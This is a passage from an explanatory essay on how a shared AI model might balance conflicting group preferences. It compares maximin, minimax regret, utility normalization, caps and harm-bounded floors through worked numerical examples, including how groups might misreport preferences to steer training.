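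These results are limited evidence about a policy that everyone shares. The improvement comes from serving groups differently, so lovers of one coffee don't have to give it up for anyone else. There was also little room to improve, since choosing a coffee at random already gave a distortion of 1.12. A second test used an AI model's ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, from the viewpoints of sixteen imaginary people. In that test, the distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for the single lottery and 1.74 for random choice.

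### Extreme and inflexible groups

Extreme groups still have influence after noise is removed. In the linear regression problem that Mo and colleagues studied, each group has an ideal model, which we can picture as a point on a map. If the groups' input data have the same spread, minimax regret selects the centre of the smallest circle that contains every point. Groups inside the circle have no influence, however large they are.

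The earlier example about answer length is the one-dimensional case. For each group, some policy produces exactly the length it wants, so the group's regret under any policy is the distance between that policy's length and the group's preferred length. Minimax regret therefore selects the same midpoint as before.

Inflexible groups also gain influence. Suppose that group F values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while a second group values each of a thousand other responses at 1 and F's at 0. Both groups' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so normalized maximin and minimax regret both give F its response half the time, even though the second group has a thousand acceptable alternatives. If eight more groups with the second group's preferences joined, F would still get its response half the time, because each new group would have the same score as the second.

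These rules also do little about harmful preferences. Group H, which wants demeaning answers about group T, gets them half the time under maximin. Normalization leaves this unchanged, and minimax regret reduces it only to 43%.

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by normalizing utilities and then adding them up. But the result depends heavily on the kind of normalization. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across all possible options and then maximises the sum. A person called Bob gives the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to every other. If there are $N$ options, rescaling to a variance of 1 makes the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else

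$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}} \approx \sqrt{N}$$

With a million options, the gap is about 1,000. Someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 after rescaling, so Bob can outvote almost 500 such people. He could outvote eight billion of them if there were more than about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. A powerful AI could easily have that many, for instance when choosing what successor to build. In that case, Bob would get his way even if everybody else thought his option was the worst.

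The post notes that the problem hardly arises when one person uses these methods to weigh moral theories that recommend different actions, because that person considers far fewer options. Rescaling to a common range instead of a common variance would also stop Bob, because his gap could never exceed 1 and he would count as one person in the sum. But under normalized maximin, he would still get his option half the time if everyone else considered it the worst.

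### Exaggeration after rescaling

Aziz describes normalization as a defence against trivial manipulation, in which people scale all their reported utilities up or down, and it does prevent this. With only two responses, a group can't exaggerate under normalized maximin because it can report only which response it prefers. But with three, it can misreport how much it likes its second choice.

Suppose A values responses a, c and b at 1, 0.8 and 0, and E values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If both groups are honest, normalized maximin gives c five times in six and b once in six, and each group's expected utility is 0.667. E can do better by understating how much it likes the compromise, c.

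| Value that E reports for c | How often the model gives b | True utility of A | True utility of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the truth | 17% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.45 | 26% | 0.593 | 0.704 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.516 | 0.742 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first three rows, the model gives c whenever it does not give b. In the last row, E's lie is too large. If E reports a value below 0.2, c no longer looks better than a coin toss between a and b, so the model never gives c. To lie well, E therefore needs a good idea of what A wants.

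If A exaggerates too, both groups may lose. If A reports 0.5 for c and E reports 0.45, the model again tosses a coin between a and b. Each group then gets 0.5, when honest reports would have given each 0.667. The same results hold for minimax regret, because everyone's utilities in this example already run from 0 to 1.

When the scales differ, minimax regret gives a group an incentive to seem to care a great deal, rather than to seem hard to please as it would under maximin. In the original example with two responses, E gets b 43% of the time if it honestly reports valuing b at 0.4. If it claims to value b at 1, its apparent gain rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and it gets b 69% of the time.

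Minimax regret at least removes the reward for carelessness. In the earlier example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, labeler 1 could take control under maximin by answering half the questions at random. Under minimax regret, labeler 1 would get the preferred response two thirds of the time by answering honestly, and random answers would reduce that to half the time.

### Does regret also discount real need?

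To see how these rules treat an expensive taste, suppose Steve and Harry have £20 to divide between them. Each pound gives Steve 1 unit of welfare and Harry 5, so with all the money Steve could reach 20 units and Harry could reach 100.

| Rule | Steve's money | Harry's money |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | £16.67 | £3.33 |
| Normalized maximin | £10 | £10 |
| Minimax regret | £3.33 | £16.67 |

Normalized maximin produces the equal division that Dworkin defends, without relying on prices or on how Steve acquired his taste. Minimax regret goes further and gives Harry most of the money because he gets more out of each pound.

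Suppose instead that Steve has an illness that makes everything he needs cost five times as much. The numbers and results stay the same. Dworkin would give this Steve extra money through the hypothetical insurance scheme, and so would Arneson and Cohen if he could not have avoided the illness. Normalized maximin gives him no more than Harry, and minimax regret gives him much less. A shared model raises the same difficulty. The verse group and the screen-reader group can have identical utilities, and then each rule reduces the two groups' influence equally.

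The choice of benchmark is also open to question. A group's best outcome is the one it would get if the developer trained the model for that group alone. By Dworkin's standard of reasonable regret, a group that shares a model with others cannot complain that it does not control every answer. Yet a regret objective compares the group's actual outcome with the one it would get from a model trained for it alone, even when that model's policy would be terrible for everybody else.

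For other groups the benchmark is too low. Speakers of a language that the model handles badly might value every response it can give at between 0.10 and 0.15. Their regret can never exceed 0.05, so a group that gets 0.9 when it could have had 1 takes priority over them. This is defensible when choosing among existing policies, because none of them would do much for these speakers. However, their best outcome may be poor only because the developer collected little training data in their language. If more data would make responses worth 0.8 possible, their regret would not rise to reflect this until the developer had collected that data. A developer who used regret to decide whose data to collect next would therefore pass over these speakers, even though the model serves them worst.

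## Capping claims and guaranteeing minimums

Another approach leaves the groups' utilities as they are and limits what a group can claim because its utility is low. A cap limits the weight or influence that a group can gain. A floor guarantees each group a minimum utility, and the developer maximises the average once every group has it. A floor also caps a group's claim, because the group loses its priority once it reaches the minimum. Under maximin, group E keeps its priority until A is worse off than E, however well off E becomes.

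### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires each person to have enough. Harry Frankfurt gave its best-known defence in 1987, arguing that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others. Later writers separated two ideas within the view. One is that bringing people up to the threshold of having enough is especially important, and the other is that inequalities above the threshold give nobody a claim to more. The second idea limits what people can claim because of expensive tastes. In an example from Roger Crisp, someone can give fine wine either to rich people or to even richer people, and it seems odd to favour the first group because they have less.

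Suppose Steve and Harry again have £20 to divide, and each pound gives Steve 1 unit of welfare and Harry 5. Maximin gives Steve £16.67. If 8 units count as enough, Steve's claim stops at £8, and Harry can have the other £12. But an expensive taste still brings extra money below the threshold. If Steve got only half a unit from each pound, he would need £16 to have enough.

### Mixing the average with the worst case

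Ramesh and colleagues cap a group's weight when they mix their worst-group objective with the average. Their version uses losses, but the same idea in terms of utilities is to maximise

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g s_g\,u_g(\pi) + \chi \min_g u_g(\pi)$$

Here $s_g$ is a weight the developer fixes in advance, such as the group's population share, and $\chi$ is a number between 0 and 1. The objective is the average when $\chi = 0$ and maximin when $\chi = 1$. A group's total weight is at most $(1-\chi)s_g + \chi$, which it reaches when it is the only group at the minimum. With $\chi = 0.5$, group E's limit is 52.5%.

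That is below the 57% that E needs to get response b in the original example, so the model always gives a. If the model gives a with probability $p$, the part of the objective that depends on $p$ is

$$(0.365 - 0.665\chi)\,p$$

The best choice is $p = 1$ when the bracket is positive and $p = 0$ when it is negative. The bracket changes sign when $\chi$ is about 0.55, so the model switches from always giving a to always giving b as $\chi$ rises past that value. A developer who sets $\chi$ at 0.5 hoping for a compromise gets the same policy as under plain averaging. A KL penalty makes the switch between responses gradual. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives each response half the time, raising $\chi$ from 0.45 to 0.65 lowers the frequency of a from 66% to 34%.

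A cap on weight limits how much others can lose for each unit that the worst-off group gains. At $\chi = 0.5$, a member of A can lose at most about 1.1 units for each unit that a member of E gains. The policy therefore changes sooner when E's gains require smaller losses from others.

| Version of the example | Value of $\chi$ at which the policy changes | Policy below it | Policy above it |
|---|---|---|---|
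| c is available | 0.10 | always a | always c |
| E values b at 0.8 | 0.33 | always a | a 27%, b 73% |
| E values b at 0.4 | 0.55 | always a | always b |

With $\chi$ at 0.2, the model would adopt the compromise c but make neither of the other changes. Under maximin, E gained control by being harder to please, whereas here being harder to please can make it lose all control. But the mixture does not depend on why a group is expensive. If the members of E are blind and b describes a chart in words, a model with $\chi$ at 0.5 gives them the chart every time.

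The cap also hardly depends on group size. At $\chi = 0.5$, a group with one millionth of the population can have just over 50% of the weight. A developer could instead limit each group's weight to a multiple of its share of the population. A multiple of ten would allow E 50% and the tiny group 0.001%. That would stop a few coordinated accounts from steering the model, but it would also leave very small minorities with almost no protection.

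### A clamp that hardly limits anything

Lee and colleagues put a different kind of limit on the adversary that steers their training towards badly served trade-offs. The adversary sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that add up to one, and training draws its trade-offs from that distribution. Each objective has one parameter, and its average weight is that parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. They clamp every parameter between 0.001 and 100.

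Even with the clamp, one of two objectives can have an average weight of 99.999%. The lower limit instead keeps the adversary's estimates from becoming too erratic. The upper limit keeps the trade-offs slightly spread out, so even with both parameters at 100, each weight varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

A narrower clamp would be a real cap. Limits of 1 and 3, for instance, would keep both average weights between 25% and 75%. But these weights apply to objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a clamp would restrain a demanding group only if the developer gave each group its own objective.

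### Tying influence to population share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, limit a group's influence over the policy itself. They treat everybody with the same favourite response as one group. A method has population-bounded manipulability if, whatever a group with share $s$ reports, the probability of its favourite response is at most

$$\gamma_1 s + \gamma_2$$

where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two numbers add up to one. Only a group that includes everyone can then be sure of getting its favourite every time. Maximin fails this test for any choice of the numbers, because it gives E its favourite every time with 5% of the population.

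Kim and colleagues' own method uses only pooled comparisons and requires no record of who made them. For each response, it finds the rival against which that response does worst. People whose favourite is x prefer x to every rival, so if only 30% prefer x to some rival, x can be the favourite of at most 30%. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit. They prove that a group with share $s$ cannot raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+s)/2$.

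For a group of 5%, the limit is 52.5%, but a group can approach its limit only if its favourite is widely popular. If the group is a minority and at least half of all people prefer some rival, its favourite cannot get more than half the probability. In the original example, the scores of a and b are 0.95 and 0.05, so the model gives b 5% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how much a group could raise the probability of its favourite film by lying. The average gain was 0.061 under standard RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. It was below 0.001 under a version of their own method that leans slightly towards popular films.

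The basic version gave every film at least 49% of the probability proportional to its share of first choices, whereas RLHF gave some people's favourites none. But people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The method did less well with a three-billion-parameter language model. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share, although direct preference optimisation gave that group almost nothing. The language model tests did not measure manipulation.

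Counting first choices also leaves out compromises that would take little from the majority. If option c is available, it becomes E's favourite, and the model gives option a 95% of the time and option c 5%, which leaves E with a utility of 0.13. Always giving option c would raise E's utility to 0.7 and lower the utility of each member of A by only 0.1.

### Harm-bounded alignment

Wojtowicz and colleagues use floors instead. Their harm-bounded alignment chooses the policy that achieves

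$$\max_\pi \sum_g s_g\,u_g(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_g(\pi) \ge b_g \text{ for every } g$$

where $b_g$ is the floor for group $g$. They state the rule for individuals and note that it works in the same way for groups. They also prove that the best policy maximises a weighted sum in which each group has its usual weight plus an extra amount:

$$\sum_g (s_g + \eta_g)\,u_g(\pi)$$

The extra weight $\eta_g$ is never negative, and it is zero for any group above its floor.

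If the floor is 0.2 for both A and E, then in the original example E reaches it when the model gives b a third of the time. A's utility is then 0.767, and the average is 0.738, compared with 0.860 under averaging and 0.495 under maximin. E's extra weight is about 1.22, which brings E to 57% of the total weight, the same share it would need for the model to give b every time. The floor doesn't reduce E's weight, but E has no further claim once its utility reaches 0.2.

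The extra weight is also the rate at which the average falls as the floor rises, so raising E's floor by 0.01 lowers the average by about 0.012. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rate never decreases as floors rise. If c is available, the model can meet the same floor by giving c one time in six and a otherwise. The average is then 0.849, and the rate drops to 0.11.

As with maximin, a developer who trained on a weighted average with the right weights could still end up with a policy that misses the floor. The developer would need to adjust the weights during training, raising a group's weight while the group is below its floor and lowering the weight afterwards.

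### Where to set the floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four ways to set floors. The table applies them to the original example, where choosing between a and b at random gives E 0.25 and A 0.70.

| What the floor guarantees each group | E's floor | How often the model gives b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as under a random dictatorship | 0.115 | 5% | 0.842 |
| At most 5% of its largest possible gain over random choice lost | 0.2425 | 47.5% | 0.687 |
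| As much as under random choice | 0.25 | 50% | 0.678 |
| The maximin value | 0.40 | 100% | 0.495 |

Each of these sets of floors has at least one policy that meets it. A developer who picks the levels directly may choose floors that no policy can meet. For example, floors of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for E are impossible together, because A's floor requires a at least half the time and E's requires b at least two thirds of the time.

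The first three floors compare what a group gets only with what other policies would give the same group, so they need no common zero point or scale, although the average that the developer maximises still needs both. They also give no priority to the noisy group, which is already above all three. Only the random dictatorship's floor depends on E's size. With the random-choice floor, E would get b half the time even if it had one member.

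That floor is less restrictive when it applies to a group's average over many questions, because the group can give way where it cares less. Suppose two questions are equally common and A prefers its own answer by 0.4 on both. E prefers its own answer by 0.6 on the first question and 0.2 on the second. A separate random-choice floor for each question would give E its way half the time on both. With a single floor across the two, the model can always follow A on the second question if it follows E two thirds of the time on the first. E is then as well off as under random choice, and A gets its way in two thirds of all answers instead of half.

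### What floors cost real annotators

For the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data, the average fell further as Wojtowicz and colleagues raised the guaranteed minimums. They also show that a policy that gives everyone at least as much as the random dictatorship must do at least as well on average. Guaranteeing that minimum can therefore lower the average by no more than the random dictatorship's own shortfall from the highest possible average, which the researchers measured as a percentage of the largest possible average gain over random choice.

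| Choices | Most that the floor can cost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Driverless-car dilemmas | 41.8% | 41 points |

A gap of 60 points means a split of 80 to 20. The random dictatorship leaves some annotators worse off than random choice, so this floor would not protect everyone from doing worse than random choice. The same argument gives no useful limit for a floor at the level of random choice, because random choice has no gain over itself.

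All these floors apply to estimated preferences. On the language model data, the estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. A more flexible utility formula gave estimates of each person's welfare that had a correlation of 0.79 with the original ones. Somebody just above the floor on one set of estimates could easily be below it on the other.

### Limiting what a group costs everyone else

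Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the opposite constraint, which limits how much others lose by accommodating a group. If $\bar{u}_{-g}$ is the average utility of everybody outside group $g$, $\pi_0$ is a reference policy and $t_g$ is the loss that the developer will tolerate, the constraint is

$$\bar{u}_{-g}(\pi) \ge \bar{u}_{-g}(\pi_0) - t_g$$

A floor raises the weight of a group that would otherwise fall below it, while a cap lowers the relative weight of a group that would otherwise harm the others too much.

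With only two groups, limiting how much A can lose because of E sets a floor for A. If the reference policy always gives a and the tolerance is 0.2, A must get at least 0.7. A floor of 0.2 for E leaves A with 0.767, so both constraints can be met. With a tolerance of 0.1, A must get at least 0.8, and they can't both be met.

The constraint adds little to averaging when it applies to one person among thousands, because the average for everyone else is almost the same as the average for everyone. To restrain a taste that many people share, the developer has to apply the limit to the whole group. The experiments tested floors but not these limits.

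A third constraint makes protection depend on its price. It assigns each person a degree of public spirit, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. Compared with a reference policy, a person accepts a loss if

$$(1-\gamma) \times \text{own loss} \le \gamma \times \text{gain in the average}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ nobody accepts any loss, and at $\gamma = 1$ everyone accepts any loss that raises the average. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b half the time each. As the policy moves towards a, each member of E loses 0.3 for every 0.365 that the average gains. The policy therefore stays at half each when $\gamma$ is below about 0.45, and always gives a when $\gamma$ is above that. This threshold and the mixture's threshold of 0.55 add up to one because both rules weigh E's loss against the average in the same way.

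### Minimums for training data

Developers can also set group minimums before they train the model. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses an AI system to predict people's preferences from their profiles and can afford human labels for only some comparisons. They measure how accurately the resulting data represent each person as one minus the average squared error, counting comparisons with a human label as having no error.

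Maximising average accuracy can provably leave a group below a minimum that the budget could have met. If the budget can meet every group's minimum at once, then for some choice of group weights, at least one allocation that maximises the weighted sum of accuracies meets them all. As with harm-bounded alignment, other allocations may reach the same weighted sum and still miss a minimum.

In their experiments, Ding and colleagues used weights rather than explicit minimums. They gave priority to people whose preferences the AI predicted badly, and doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population. They then trained models on synthetic preferences, replacing the AI's labels with the true ones for 20% of comparisons. This closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in preference prediction between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels.

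Human labels are a divisible resource, like the money that Steve and Harry share. A group whose preferences an AI predicts badly is expensive in the original sense, since the AI needs more labels to predict them with ordinary accuracy, though that is hardly the members' fault. Minimums of this kind can correct neglect, but they do not determine what a shared model should do once the developer knows that two groups want different things.

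### Expensive tastes below the floor

A group has priority only until it reaches the floor, but below the floor the hardest group to satisfy still has the most control. The table shows the effect of a floor of 0.2 as the value E places on b varies.

| E's value for b | How often the model gives b | Average | Price of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 91% | 0.520 | 3.40 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.738 | 1.22 |
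| 0.8 | 14% | 0.811 | 0.49 |

E gets 0.2 in every row, and the less it likes b, the more often it gets b. If E valued b at only 0.15, no policy could meet the floor, and a developer who tried to get E as close to the floor as possible would always give b, as maximin does.

Combining a floor with a cap avoids this. The developer can subtract a penalty from the average for each unit by which a group falls below its floor, rather than forbidding any shortfall. With a penalty of 2 per unit, the model meets E's floor in the second and third rows, where raising E's score by one unit lowers the average by less than 2. In the first row it lowers the average by more than 2, so the model always gives a. Impossible floors are no longer a problem either, because the rule does not exclude any policy.

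The people with the greatest needs may also be the hardest to help, but floors can differ between groups. A developer could guarantee a high level to the screen-reader group however much that takes, give the verse group a low floor, and leave out harmful preferences. Regret and normalized utility don't incorporate this judgement. To set the floors, though, the developer still has to know why each group wants what it wants.

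### Claiming to be below the floor

Floors can reward false reports as much as maximin does. Suppose the floor is 0.2 and E claims that a is worth nothing to it, when the true value is 0.1. E then appears to need b half the time instead of a third. E gets complete control if it reports a value of 0.2 for b instead of 0.4, because it then appears to reach the floor only when the model gives b every time.

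The penalty does not prevent this. With a penalty of 2, E can make the model always give b by reporting 0 for a and 0.2 for b. Mixing the average with the worst case has a similar weakness, because a small lie can make the policy switch abruptly. At $\chi = 0.5$, E changes the policy from always giving a to always giving b by reporting 0.03 for a instead of 0.1.

The random-choice floor resists such lies when there are only two responses, because it depends only on which one E prefers. With several questions, E can lie about which ones matter. In the two-question example, E could claim to prefer its own answer on the second question by 0.5 instead of 0.2. The model would still follow A there, but to make up for E's larger apparent loss, it would follow E 92% of the time on the first question instead of 67%. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this kind of exaggeration by using only people's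 rankings of responses. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a compromise that people mind only slightly from a concession that they mind a lot.

### Who decides what is enough

Someone has to choose the floors and weights, and small changes can have large effects. In the original example, each increase of 0.1 in E's floor, from 0.1 to 0.4, moves another third of the answers from a to b. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever makes the choice, and they leave open who that should be. They note that pooled training involves a similar choice, since developers decide whose comparisons to collect. Stating the floors openly at least allows people to contest them.

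It also helps to define "enough" by something a developer can test, rather than as a utility of 0.2. For the screen-reader group, it could mean being able to use the answer, and the developer could test whether the software reads a sample of answers correctly. Because the result would not depend on reported satisfaction, the group could not raise its priority by appearing dissatisfied, and blind users who were content with a model that served them badly would still be protected. Most differences of style have no comparable test, since there is no way to check, for example, how much verse is enough for a person who likes it.
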